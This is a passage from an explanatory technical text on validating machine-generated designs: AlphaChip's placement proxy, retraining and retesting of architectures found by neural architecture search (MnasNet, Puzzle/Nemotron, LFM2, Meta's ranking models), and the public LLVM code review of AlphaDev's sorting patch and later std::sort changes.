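The new results favor Google on one point, because AlphaChip did about as well in the updated test without a helpful initial placement. The 2023 paper had suggested that some of AlphaChip's quality came from an initial placement made by a commercial tool, which Google used when clustering standard cells. Goldie and colleagues reported that leaving this placement out made no real difference on a TPU block, where wirelength went from 5,176 to 5,133.

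These experiments are strong evidence that the published method, with the released network, doesn't beat good alternatives on public designs, but weaker evidence about the version Google uses today. The released network was trained on TPU blocks, which may differ from the open-source test designs in ways that matter. Google now recommends newer software for placing the standard cells, which Cheng and colleagues left out of the main comparison because they were testing the 2021 claims. The 7-nanometre designs in that comparison also use a technology model made for research rather than one from a real factory.

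### How well the proxy predicts the result

Cheng and colleagues also tested the proxy directly. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with proxy scores below 1.0, and measured each after full routing. A pair of layouts agrees if the one with the better proxy score also has the better final result. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so a correlation of 0.402 means that about 70% of pairs agree, compared with 50% by chance.

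| Final measure | Correlation with proxy score | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

Goldie and colleagues had dismissed a similar result from the 2023 paper. They argued that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that the test covered one old design and excluded layouts with poor scores. Excluding poor layouts does matter, since a proxy can separate terrible layouts from decent ones and still fail to rank the decent ones. But a search ends by choosing among its best candidates, and among those the proxy was almost useless for predicting timing.

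Nine training runs from scratch on the same design ended with proxy scores between 0.934 and 0.965, a difference of about 3%, but their total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. With that much variation, a comparison based on one layout per block, like the one in 2021, can't establish a small advantage in timing.

The proxy can also undervalue good layouts. On one 45-nanometre design, the human layout's proxy score was 30% worse than AlphaChip's (1.263 against 0.970). After routing, however, the human layout had 22% less wire and 78% less total negative slack.

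An engineer can work around much of this by running the commercial tool on several of the candidates that score best on the proxy. The proxy then only has to place a good layout among them.

### Safe to manufacture, or better than the alternatives?

Use in shipped chips is strong evidence that AlphaChip's layouts were safe to manufacture. Signoff applies the same rules whether a neural network or a person placed the macros. After manufacture, the chips ran real workloads in Google's data centres, and Google used more of AlphaChip's layouts in each of the next two TPU generations. The critics' experiments also support this conclusion. After routing, AlphaChip's layouts broke no manufacturing rules in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth every method had violations because of a flaw in the test set-up.

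This evidence is about the finished layouts. If engineers repaired a slow path or a crowded area before tapeout, the chip would work just as well, and no published figure would show the repair. A company without Google's later checks therefore shouldn't assume that it can send AlphaChip's output straight to a factory.

Google's adoption of AlphaChip is weaker evidence that the method is better than the alternatives. Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project whose efficiency matters far more to Google than a paper does. That is a good argument that the layouts weren't much worse than the available alternatives. But the TPU team could reasonably adopt AlphaChip even if it weren't the best method, because a layout that only equals a human one is still worth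 using if it takes hours instead of weeks.

The most relevant evidence that AlphaChip produces better layouts than commercial placers is a blind study Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the first placer were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 untied blocks only about 2.5% of the time.

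Goldie and colleagues say that licence agreements prevented them from publishing the comparison in full. Outsiders therefore don't know which products Google tested, how much effort went into configuring them, or by how much AlphaChip outperformed them. The two tests have no design in common, so the study may well be right about TPU blocks in 2020 and the San Diego results may also be right about public designs.

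## Retraining and retesting architectures found by neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what operation each performs, how large they are and how they connect. Changing the architecture changes what the network computes. Even if engineers train the old and new networks equally well on the same data, the two will disagree on some inputs, so the old outputs can't serve as a reference. Engineers instead measure how good the new network's answers are, what computing resources it needs, and how it handles inputs unlike those used in the search.

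Fully training every candidate would take too long, so the search scores candidates with a proxy metric, such as accuracy after a short training run. Engineers then fully train only the few that score best.

### From 8,000 candidates to 15

*MnasNet* (2018), a Google paper on image-recognition networks for phones, follows the usual sequence:

1. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes a batch of architectures.
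2. The system trains each one for five passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then measures accuracy on 50,000 images set aside from the training data.
3. It runs each network on a Pixel 1 phone to measure latency, the time needed to process one image.
4. It combines accuracy and latency into a reward, which it uses to adjust the controller.
5. After about 8,000 candidates, the researchers take the best 15, train them fully, and test them on ImageNet's official validation images, which the search has not used.

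The reward is

accuracy × (latency / target)^w, with w = −0.07.

The researchers chose this value of w because doubling a network's latency usually made it about 5% more accurate in relative terms. Since 1.05 × 2^−0.07 is almost exactly 1, a network that is twice as slow and 5% more accurate gets almost the same reward.

The target was 75 milliseconds. One of the finished networks, MnasNet-A3, had an accuracy of 76.7% and a latency of 103 milliseconds, so its reward would be

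0.767 × (103 / 75)^−0.07 = 0.767 × 0.978 = 0.750.

The table gives the same calculation for other networks, using their accuracy after full training. MobileNetV2 is a human-designed network.

| Network | Accuracy | Latency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 75 ms | 0.720 |
| MobileNetV2, larger version | 74.7% | 143 ms | 0.714 |
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2% | 78 ms | 0.750 |
| MnasNet-A2 | 75.6% | 84 ms | 0.750 |
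| MnasNet-A3 | 76.7% | 103 ms | 0.750 |

The three MnasNet networks tie on reward because the researchers designed the formula to let one search produce several good compromises between speed and accuracy. All three exceed the 75-millisecond target, so an app with a strict time limit would need a separate check or a formula that penalizes slow networks more heavily. *MnasNet* also describes a version that ignores latency below the target and uses w = −1 above it, which would lower A3's reward to 0.558.

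Fully training 15 finalists instead of one gives some protection against a misleading short run. But a good network that learns slowly may never become a finalist, as with AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascade.

### How much of the early gains came from the search

By 2019, many papers had reported record accuracies for architectures found by NAS, and two groups of researchers tested how much of the improvement came from the search itself.

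In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tried one of the simplest alternatives: picking architectures at random, training each briefly, and continuing to train only the most promising. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their best network had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

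Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Six came with code for both the search and the final evaluation, but none gave the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they used the same procedure to train the architectures it found and random architectures from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the random average. Only one of those 13 was on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which researchers had tuned the methods' settings.

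They then trained eight random architectures on CIFAR-10 with recipes that differed in things like the length of training and the random alterations made to the images. The most elaborate recipe improved accuracy by more than three percentage points over the simplest, while the largest improvement from any search method was 0.69 points. The elaborate recipe also made the networks wider, which is arguably a change of architecture, so training alone may account for somewhat less than the full gain. Still, if a new network is trained with a new recipe and compared with an old network's published accuracy, the recipe's gain could easily be credited to the search.

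Even a fair comparison can be too noisy to show which architecture is best. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the random seed. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.48, so about 74% of pairs kept their order. Accuracy changed by only 0.13 percentage points on average, but this was enough to change the ranking because the architectures were so close in accuracy. Across 214 random architectures, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points.

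Changing the size of the network also reordered the candidates. Searches often used a network with eight repeated units, called cells, while the final network had 20. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of cells, some of the 32 architectures shifted by up to 18 places in the ranking. They recommend averaging the final accuracy over several random seeds.

These results show why a searched network needs a random baseline and a comparison with the same training recipe. They come mostly from a search space in which almost every architecture is good, so they don't show that searching is pointless when the options differ more.

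The later *FBNetV3* (2021) searched for the architecture and the training recipe together. Searching for the recipe alone also made existing networks considerably more accurate. One, a version of ResNeXt, reached 82.6% accuracy on ImageNet and beat a version trained on a billion extra images.

### Checking the shortcut before relying on it

Meta's ranking models predict outcomes such as whether a user will click on an item. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Rankitect* that a typical one trains on more than 50 billion examples. They therefore needed a substitute for long training, and they measured how well two shortcuts predicted its results before choosing one.

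Early stopping trains each candidate architecture separately on a small amount of data. Weight sharing first trains one very large network that contains every candidate, and each candidate then starts with its part of that network's weights.

Wen and colleagues trained 60 random architectures on 28 billion examples each and compared the resulting ranking with those from shortcuts such as weight sharing and early stopping. Weight sharing was better when candidates got very little further training, because they started from weights that were already trained. This advantage disappeared beyond about 200 million examples. Wen and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be a poor starting point for individual candidates. Early stopping after 3 billion examples gave a Kendall correlation of about 0.8, meaning that it put about 90% of pairs in the same order as full training.

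Researchers used early stopping to score 5,000 architectures, then trained the best 100 for longer, dropping the weaker ones along the way. They compared the remaining four with the production model after 65 billion examples. The best reduced the prediction loss by 0.10%, which they consider significant for these systems.

Two methods based on weight sharing used about 145 times less computing than this search and also found competitive models, though Wen and colleagues had to simplify the search to use these methods. A less accurate shortcut can therefore be worth using if the models it finds are then fully trained.

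The baseline can also change during a search. While Wen and colleagues were working, Meta's engineers designed a stronger network called DHEN, and the researchers then searched for better layer sizes within it. The network they found needed about as much computation as the engineers' tuned version, and its loss was more than 0.02% lower after 90 billion examples.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML for Large Capacity Modeling of Meta's Ranking Systems*, found a way to make short training more informative. Stopping early favors networks that improve quickly and then level off. They therefore fitted a line to the last part of each learning curve and extended it:

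predicted loss = current loss + slope × additional training.

Suppose network A's loss is 0.05% below the baseline and is no longer improving relative to it. Network B's loss is 0.04% below the baseline and improves by another 0.01 percentage points with every 5 billion examples. After 10 billion more examples, B's predicted loss is 0.06% below the baseline, so B ranks higher. On one type of model, the ranking after 11 billion examples had a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking after the usual 25 billion. Taking the rate of improvement into account raised the correlation to 0.87.

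Yin and colleagues also included a random search baseline, which many earlier papers lacked. With 150 trials each, their method reduced the loss by 0.093% and random search reduced it by 0.064%. Their method was worth using, although random search achieved about two-thirds of the gain.

Both Meta teams then ran an online A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. The online test matters because the old model influenced which items users saw, and so which clicks were recorded. Yin and colleagues tested an Instagram model for 12 days and report a statistically significant gain over the production model. Their model was slightly more accurate than a large hand-designed one but handled 8% fewer queries per second. Wen and colleagues also report a significant gain for one of their models. Neither paper reports the size of the online gain or whether Meta launched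 the model for all users.

A network that improves one product may not improve another. Wen and colleagues took two networks they had found for one product and trained them for three others. The table shows the changes relative to each product's existing model. A negative change in loss is an improvement.

| Product | Smaller network: loss | Smaller network: computation | Larger network: loss | Larger network: computation |
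|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053% | −34.5% | −0.173% | +20% |
| 2 | +0.04% | −40% | −0.25% | +7% |
| 3 | −0.099% | −31.5% | −0.254% | +23% |

The paper calls this strong transferability. Most of the results support that description, but the smaller network made slightly worse predictions for the second product. Whether a 40% saving in computation justifies worse predictions depends on the product, so each product needs its own test.

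### Puzzle: replacing a language model's parts

Fully training even a few finalists from scratch may cost too much for a large language model. Meta, for example, trained Llama-3.1-70B on more than 15 trillion tokens. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA avoids training from scratch by starting with a trained model, called the parent, and replacing some of its parts with ones that need less computation.

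Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers. Each contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position in the text separately. Puzzle searches over six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part. These include replacing the part with a smaller version or removing it. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

The search has four steps:

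1. It trains each replacement to imitate the original part. The replacement receives the same input as the original and learns to produce a similar output.
2. It puts one replacement at a time into the otherwise unchanged parent and measures how much the model's predictions change.
3. It measures the memory and running time of each replacement on the target hardware.
4. A solver chooses one option for every layer, minimizing the sum of the scores from step 2 while keeping the whole model within limits on memory and speed.

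The score that worked best in step 2 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. If the parent gives a token probability p and the modified model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The parent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the modified model gives 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence is

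0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 0.026.

If the two models agreed exactly, it would be 0. Puzzle averages this over many positions in a sample of text.

Adding the scores is an approximation. If one replacement in layer 3 scores 0.01 and another in layer 40 scores 0.02, the solver estimates 0.03 for a model with both. But the replacement in layer 40 was trained on the parent's normal signals, and in the assembled model it receives signals that the replacement in layer 3 has altered. Errors can build up from layer to layer, so the assembled model needs more training and a completely new evaluation.

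NVIDIA trained its assembled model, Nemotron-51B, on 45 billion tokens to match the parent's internal signals and predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score rose from 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with the parent's 81.7%. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, it rose from 8.67 to 8.99, slightly above the parent's 8.93.

Across 11 benchmark results, Nemotron-51B kept an average of 98.4% of its parent's score, with a low of 93.4% in summarization. In a blind test, human judges rated the two models about equally. With both models in their best configurations, Nemotron-51B processed 1.76 to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each H100 GPU as its parent. The speedup would be 5.08 if the parent were restricted to a single GPU, but Bercovich and colleagues sensibly use 2.17 as the headline figure.

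They also tested whether the solver's choices mattered. The table compares models whose parts were chosen in different ways. All of the models are at least as fast as Nemotron-51B, and none received the final training.

| How the parts were chosen | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Solver, all options | 78.4% |
| Solver, only keeping or removing parts | 75.4% |
| One layer at a time, with a simple rule | 70.7% |
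| Largest parts that fit | 23.1% |

A score of 23.1% is no better than guessing among four answers. In another test, the researchers picked trained parts at random within the same speed constraint and gave the assembled model 10 billion tokens of further training. It scored 66.0%, while Nemotron-51B scored 79.7% after the same amount of training. Selection mattered much more here than in the image networks Yang and colleagues studied, probably because Puzzle's options range from a complete part to nothing.

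Another experiment shows how a held-out set can miss a loss. Using a smaller Llama model, Bercovich and colleagues split MMLU's subjects into two halves and scored replacements by their accuracy on one half. The gain carried over to the other half, where the resulting model got 66.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model built with the usual divergence score. However, its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, was 7.57, compared with 8.06 for the other model. The held-out questions were still multiple choice, so they didn't measure this loss.

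Nemotron-51B was also weaker on long texts. NVIDIA had trained it only on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens. It kept over 96% of its parent's score on a long-text benchmark at 16,000 tokens, but its performance declined beyond 64,000. NVIDIA trained a later model, Nemotron-49B, on an additional 10 billion tokens of longer sequences, and it kept 98% of its parent's score at 64,000 tokens and 95% at 128,000.

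### Testing speed on the target device

Liquid AI makes small language models for phones and laptops. An earlier prototype of its architecture search used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to estimate quality, and cache size to estimate efficiency. The company changed the search because these measures did not reliably predict performance on real tasks or speed and memory use on real devices, according to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). It found that fixing this mismatch mattered much more than which search method it used.

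The new search trains every candidate on the same reference data and scores it on more than 50 internal evaluations, including mathematics, following instructions and several languages. It also runs each candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop processor, using the software that Liquid AI planned to ship, and discards any that need too much memory or respond too slowly. The measurements include the 95th percentile of the time per token, because a network with frequent long pauses can still have a good median.

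The search repeatedly chose a simple design in which most layers use short convolutions, which combine each token with a few neighbors, and a small number use attention. Adding more elaborate components from other recent models didn't improve overall quality and usually made the network slower or increased its memory use. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison because the evaluation suite is internal, but they can test the finished models, whose weights are public.

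Liquid AI ran the published speed tests on a Galaxy S25, a newer phone than the one used in the search. The table gives tokens per second for three models of similar size, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Phone, reading the prompt | Phone, writing | Laptop, reading the prompt | Laptop, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 335 | 69.8 | 2,784 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 229 | 54.6 | 2,912 | 97.3 |
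| Gemma-3-1B | 377 | 67.5 | 3,972 | 103.6 |

LFM2 processed the prompt 46% faster than Llama on the phone but 4% slower on the laptop. Gemma was faster than LFM2 in three of the four tests. The report's headline claim of up to twice the speed of similar models is accurate for some competitors, but a developer choosing a model would have to test it on the intended device.

An architecture's advantage can also change with a new generation of chips. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Datacenter ML Accelerators* (Li and Jouppi, 2022) describes EfficientNet-X, a family of image networks that Google found by searching for both accuracy and measured speed. Moving from the TPUv2 to the TPUv4i, which has up to three times the peak performance, made EfficientNet-X 2.6 times as fast but made the older EfficientNet only 30% faster.

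Google put EfficientNet-X into production. Li and Jouppi report efficiency gains of up to about 40% and significant quality improvements in several internal computer vision projects. They don't describe what the product teams tested before launch. *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators* reports that EfficientNet-X was on average 1.5 to 2 times as fast as EfficientNet at comparable accuracy, but a product team would also need to know how the model performed on the team's own images.

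Google later extended the approach to recommendation models and other kinds of image networks. *Hyperscale Hardware Optimized Neural Architecture Search* (2023) presents H2O-NAS, a system that Google has also deployed in production. It improved performance by 22% to 56% and energy efficiency by 17% to 25%, with the same or better quality. The quality claim matters most for adoption and is the hardest for outsiders to confirm where it concerns Google's private models and data.

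### What benchmark scores leave out

An average score gives little information about which answers have changed. Nemotron-51B's MMLU score is 1.5 percentage points below its parent's, but the two models could differ in correctness on anywhere from 1.5% of the questions, if Nemotron-51B gets every question wrong that the parent got wrong, to 38%, if their mistakes never overlap. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, because NVIDIA trained Nemotron-51B to imitate the parent, but the two scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

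The divergence between the two models' predictions is more informative. It was 0.08 after the final training, down from 0.19 just after assembly. Engineers could also compare the models' answers to each question, which would take almost no extra work once both had been tested.

Reporting a model's score as a percentage of its parent's can make a loss look smaller than it is. Nemotron-51B kept 98.2% of its parent's MMLU score, but it answered 19.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 18.3% for the parent, which is about 8% more mistakes.

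A model can lose some abilities while its scores on the usual benchmarks barely change. Before its final alignment training, which teaches a model to give responses that people prefer, Nemotron-49B scored 81.0% on MMLU, compared with its parent's 81.7%. On Arena Hard, a test with difficult user requests, it scored 65.8, compared with the parent's 71.7. Alignment training then raised its Arena Hard score to 82.1, above the parent's, but this doesn't show that the new architecture is better, because the parent didn't get the same extra training.

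The main comparison for Nemotron-51B uses English-language tests of knowledge, reasoning, summarization, coding and conversation. These tests do not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests or how well it works in other languages. Training the model to imitate its parent may preserve these behaviors, but only testing can confirm that, and testing is especially important if the training text contained few relevant examples.

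Using a different architecture on each device can also make an app give different answers to the same input on two phones, even if both networks have the same average accuracy. *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2020) points out that developers have to tune several models to keep an app's outputs consistent, and repeat debugging and fixes for each one. The paper proposes searching for a single network that runs reasonably well on all the target devices, which gives up some speed on each device but leaves only one model to test.

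## Code review before merging: AlphaDev's patch to the LLVM library

Human experts confirmed AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention change inside Google, where outsiders can't see what they asked, but the review of AlphaDev's sorting routines was public. The routines went into libc++, LLVM's version of the C++ standard library, whose std::sort function many programs use to sort arrays. LLVM's review system automatically added the libc++ reviewer group to the patch, and a reviewer then had to formally accept it before anyone could merge it.

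Marco Gelmi of the AlphaDev team submitted patch D118029 on 24 January 2022. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) explained that reinforcement learning had generated the new routines, which would replace the existing ones for integers. The initial version changed one file and linked to benchmarks on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. By the time the patch was merged in April, it covered more number types but fewer ways of comparing them, and most of its changed lines were in tests.

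### Weak benchmarks for four items

Two days after the submission, the reviewer Klauser noticed that the benchmarks for four items were generally poor and asked whether anything could be done. Another reviewer, O'Dwyer, had noticed too but was willing to lose some speed on tiny arrays to sort large ones faster.

The AlphaDev team replied that the four-item routine did very well on random arrays and badly only when the benchmark repeatedly sorted the same ordering. With that repetition, the processor comes to predict every branch in the old code correctly, so the new code saves no time by avoiding branches. The team suspected that real programs rarely have such data, and Klauser accepted the explanation.

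It is a good explanation of the benchmark, but some real data also follows a regular pattern. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, a 2022 article about Google's work on the library, gives the example of Protocol Buffers code that often sorts nearly sorted lists. That code sorts pointers with its own comparison function, so the new routines would not have affected it. A program that sorted small, nearly ordered groups of plain numbers could still have become slower.

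Both reviewers said in their first comments that they had not looked closely at the code. Klauser wrote on 1 February that the sorting logic now looked good. O'Dwyer, who had "just glanced briefly" in January, later commented in detail on how the routines used comparison functions, but those comments don't show whether O'Dwyer also checked the sorting logic.

On 7 February, Dionne, who later accepted the patch for the project, formally requested changes. Dionne found the speedup fairly consistent for the sizes that mattered most, and attributed it to conditional moves replacing branches. The 2022 article gives the same explanation and adds that the instruction AlphaDev saved when sorting three items is unlikely to make a visible difference in benchmarks. Dionne mainly asked for simpler code. The patch had added a layer of functions to choose between the old and new routines, and future maintainers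 would have to understand it.

### When to use the new routines

Klauser asked why the patch covered only integers. Gelmi extended it to floating-point numbers and supplied benchmarks for them. Klauser then suggested including any type that was small and quick to copy, such as optional<int>, which holds either an integer or nothing.

Gelmi tried this. On Skylake the speed hardly changed, but on ARM the new version took 14.5% longer to sort four items and 13.5% longer to sort five. Gelmi thought the compiler was not producing conditional moves for this type. The patch stayed limited to ordinary numbers.

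The harder problem was the comparison function. A programmer can give std::sort a function that decides which of two items comes first. For example, the numbers in an array might be positions in a product list, and the function might look up and compare the products' prices. Each comparison could then take much longer than comparing two integers.

The old routines can stop once the order is determined. The new ones always make every comparison, because stopping early would require a branch. The table gives the number of comparisons in each version. The averages are calculated from the code, assuming that the items are distinct and every ordering is equally likely.

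| Items | Old routine, range | Old routine, average | New routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 4.92 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 10 | 7.72 | 9 |

If each comparison takes 100 nanoseconds, the comparisons in the new five-item routine take 900 nanoseconds, while those in the old one take 772 on average and only 400 if the items are already in order. The new routine avoids a few wrong branch predictions, but the time this saves can't make up for the difference.

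On 24 February, O'Dwyer asked whether complicated comparison functions would make the patch slower than the old code. O'Dwyer understood that the patch applied to numbers even with such functions. Gelmi confirmed this and said the team was "pretty certain" that such sorts would slow down, but also said that the patch was limited to simple comparisons. That last claim was wrong, because the patch at that point checked the type of the items and how they were stored, but not the comparison function.

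Dionne cleared this up on 23 March by restating the trade-off plainly and asking whether that was right. Dionne wrote that the library would ideally use the new routines only when comparing was fast relative to branching. The library can't generally determine this, so Dionne suggested enabling the routines only for trivial comparison functions. Gelmi agreed and changed the patch.

The merged code uses the new routines only if all of the following hold:

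- The items are numbers no larger than a pointer, which is 64 bits on most current machines.
- They are next to each other in memory.
- The program sorts them with the library's standard less-than or greater-than.

Many sorts of plain numbers meet these conditions. For everything else, the library keeps the old routines.

### The restriction also protects correctness

The reviewers discussed the limit on comparison functions as a question of speed. It also prevents wrong results.

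C++ requires a comparison function to return false when the two items are equal. Programmers sometimes break this rule by writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". The 2022 article shows several open-source programs whose comparison functions return true for equal items.

Suppose the three-item routine in the merged patch sorted (5, 2, 2) with such a function:

1. It compares the second item with the third. Since 2 ≤ 2 is true, it leaves them in place.
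2. It compares the third item with the first. Since 2 ≤ 5 is true, it moves the 5 to the end and keeps the 2 as the provisional middle item.
3. It compares the provisional middle item with the second item. Since 2 ≤ 2 is true, it assumes that the first item is already the smallest and leaves the 5 there.

The result is (5, 2, 5), with one of the 2s missing and the 5 duplicated. The old routine only swaps items, so it can't lose one, and here it returns the correct (2, 2, 5).

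The assumption in step 3 comes from the same reasoning that lets AlphaDev save an instruction. With a proper less-than, the provisional middle item can be smaller than the second item only if it is the original first item. With "less than or equal to", a tie also passes the comparison, so the assumption can fail. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests could not expose this problem because the assembly programs always compare numbers properly.

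The new routines can also change the order of items that compare as equal. If a program sorts 1, 12 and 22 by their last digit, the old routine returns 1, 12, 22, but the new one would return 1, 22, 12. C++ permits either order, but programs come to depend on the one they have always gotten. When Google prepared to change std::sort, its engineers found that a couple of thousand tests relied on the order of equal items, and fixing them took about a year. The order doesn't matter for integers sorted with the standard less-than, because equal integers are interchangeable.

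The reviewers gave no sign in their comments on the restriction that they had these two problems in mind. A conservative limit can guard against mistakes nobody has identified, which is a good reason to adopt a new routine only where its benefit is clear.

### Tests that never ran the new code

O'Dwyer also noticed that the new routines made unnecessary copies of the comparison function. The C++ standard allows this, but libc++ avoids it, and LLVM's *Test that our algorithms never copy a user-provided comparator* had added an automatic check for such copies. That check should have failed on Gelmi's patch, but it passed. O'Dwyer guessed that the test data never reached the new code, and asked Gelmi to find out why and extend the test.

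Judging by the merged changes, the likely reason is that the old test used only arrays of pointers, but the new routines handle only numbers. Gelmi rewrote the test to support other types too.

The later limit on comparison functions made part of this work ineffective. The test counts copies using its own comparison function, which the merged library doesn't accept for the new routines, so the library sorts the test's arrays with the old routines instead. The test therefore can't show whether the new routines copy their comparison function. This probably does no harm, because the standard less-than and greater-than functions contain no data to copy.

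While reviewing the patch, Dionne found a more important gap in the existing tests for std::sort, which seemed to be "lacking quite a bit". Dionne asked for tests on non-numeric items and on containers that don't store their items in one continuous block, and Gelmi added both. These tests check that the rest of std::sort still works after the change, which AlphaDev's own tests of isolated assembly programs could not do.

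Gelmi also added a check that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items the same number of times. The earlier tests checked only that the output was in order, so they would have missed the number missing from the output of the AlphaDev paper's faulty 26-instruction program. The new check would also reject the (5, 2, 5) in the example above.

### Acceptance

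Dionne accepted the patch on 6 April, calling it "now a no-brainer since we've made this more conservative". Gelmi still had to address some smaller comments and wait for the automatic tests to pass. Klauser merged the patch two days later.

The final version added or removed 526 lines, 382 of them in two test files and 122 in the sorting code. Many of the test changes were mechanical, but the line counts roughly indicate how much work it took to turn a few short routines into a library change. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests had established that the assembly programs sorted every possible ordering. The reviewers had to decide where std::sort should use the C++ versions, whether the library's tests would catch a mistake, and whether other people could maintain the result.

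In 2026, engineers who read the code rejected most of the optimizations from the unattended run that Weale and colleagues describe, and a manual review for *KernelBench-Verified* confirmed faults in kernels that had passed every test. These two cases are too small and narrow to predict how often maintainers of other projects would accept AI-written patches. A maintainer can also reject correct code that adds too much complexity for a small gain.

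### A separate optimization withdrawn from LLVM 16

In April 2023, LLVM withdrew a different optimization of std::sort, written by Nilay Vaish, from its LLVM 16 release branch. It is easy to confuse with AlphaDev's because both speed up the sorting of numbers by avoiding branches. In *Modify std::sort*, Vaish (2022) used an existing algorithm, BlockQuickSort, to change how the library splits long arrays. The 2022 article describes the two patches separately and mentions reinforcement learning only for the small sorts.

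Vaish reported up to 50% better performance on numbers. During the review, Vaish offered to measure how much time Google's data centres spent in std::sort with the new version. Dionne accepted the patch in November 2022, and it was merged in December.

Problems appeared when developers began using the new library. Dionne (2023), in *Revert the bitset sort optimization*, explained that a program with an invalid comparison function could now read memory outside the array. The program may then crash or use unrelated data.

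The fault probably arose in the part of std::sort that inserts an item into a sorted stretch of the array. The code moves left past larger items until it finds one that is not larger. Normally it also checks at each step whether it has reached the start of the array. It can skip that check if an earlier step guarantees that an item to the left is small enough to stop the search. But if the comparison function returns true for every pair, no item stops the search, and the code continues past the start.

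The old std::sort had the same weakness. The 2022 article describes a sort that worked on 30 items and crashed on 31, because the library used a different method for short arrays. In the discussion of the revert, a contributor pointed out that Vaish's version skipped the check on shorter arrays as well, so more programs with invalid comparison functions could fail.

Dionne acknowledged that these functions were technically the users' mistake. But developers knew that such functions existed in real programs, and LLVM had neither warned users about the change nor given them a good way to find the problem. LLVM 16 had already been released, so Dionne removed the optimization from that branch and kept it for LLVM 17.

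LLVM then added checks at the places where std::sort could go outside the array's bounds. The checks were off by default, and according to an estimate in LLVM's change log, 99.9% of users did not enable them. In January 2024, LLVM put them in a "fast" safety mode that users could turn on. A slower debugging mode also tests whether the comparison function is consistent. It uses at most 100 items from the sorted result because testing all combinations in a long array would take too long.

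### Slower on small arrays, faster on large ones

In August 2024, Klauser simplified the code that chooses between the branching and branch-free versions of std::sort. The following month, Di Bella (2024) reported in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* that sorting small collections, such as those of 300 items or fewer, had become about 20% slower. Klauser initially preferred to fix the slowdown without reverting the change, because the code still sorted correctly.

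Kornienko put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the machine, but also reported that arrays of more than 5,000 items sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast. That gain didn't help Kornienko's team, whose production code sorted smaller arrays. Another user wrote that uncertainty about performance was blocking their internal releases.

Dionne suggested undoing the simplification and splitting it into smaller changes to find the cause. LLVM's *Revert "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit (#104902)* (2024) removed the simplification on 20 September.

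A month later, Kutenin, a Google engineer who had worked on the newer std::sort, explained that the simplification was correct and had fixed a problem introduced on 1 February 2023. Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit (#104902)*, restored the simplification on 30 October, judging that the gain on large inputs made it worthwhile overall.

The restored code suggests that the library's precompiled sort was using the older branching code in 2023 because of a type mismatch. The library used branch-free code only if the comparison function was on a short list. That list contained only reference types, which C++ marks with an ampersand, but the precompiled sort supplied the same function as a plain type. The simplified version ignores this difference.

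AlphaDev's small sorts depend on the same check. If this reading is right, the precompiled sort skipped these sorts too, although they were still in the library. It would still have sorted every array correctly, so neither the old tests nor Gelmi's permutation check could have detected the problem. About 19 months passed between the faulty change and Klauser's first simplification. Kutenin wrote that the developers had missed the slowdown "by accident".

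A benchmark run after every change to the library could have caught it earlier. But small benchmarks can also exaggerate a gain, because their data stays in fast memory. Kutenin recalled that when Google first introduced branch-free splitting across its fleet, the improvement was 10% to 15%, much less than in the small benchmarks.

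## Rollout and measurement after deployment

Slow code can go unnoticed for months if its results are correct, as happened with the small sorts in LLVM's library. A company that runs its own data centres can reduce this risk with a staged rollout, in which it deploys a change gradually and measures the effects as it goes. A staged rollout can also expose wrong results that earlier tests missed, but only if the engineers measure something that the fault affects.

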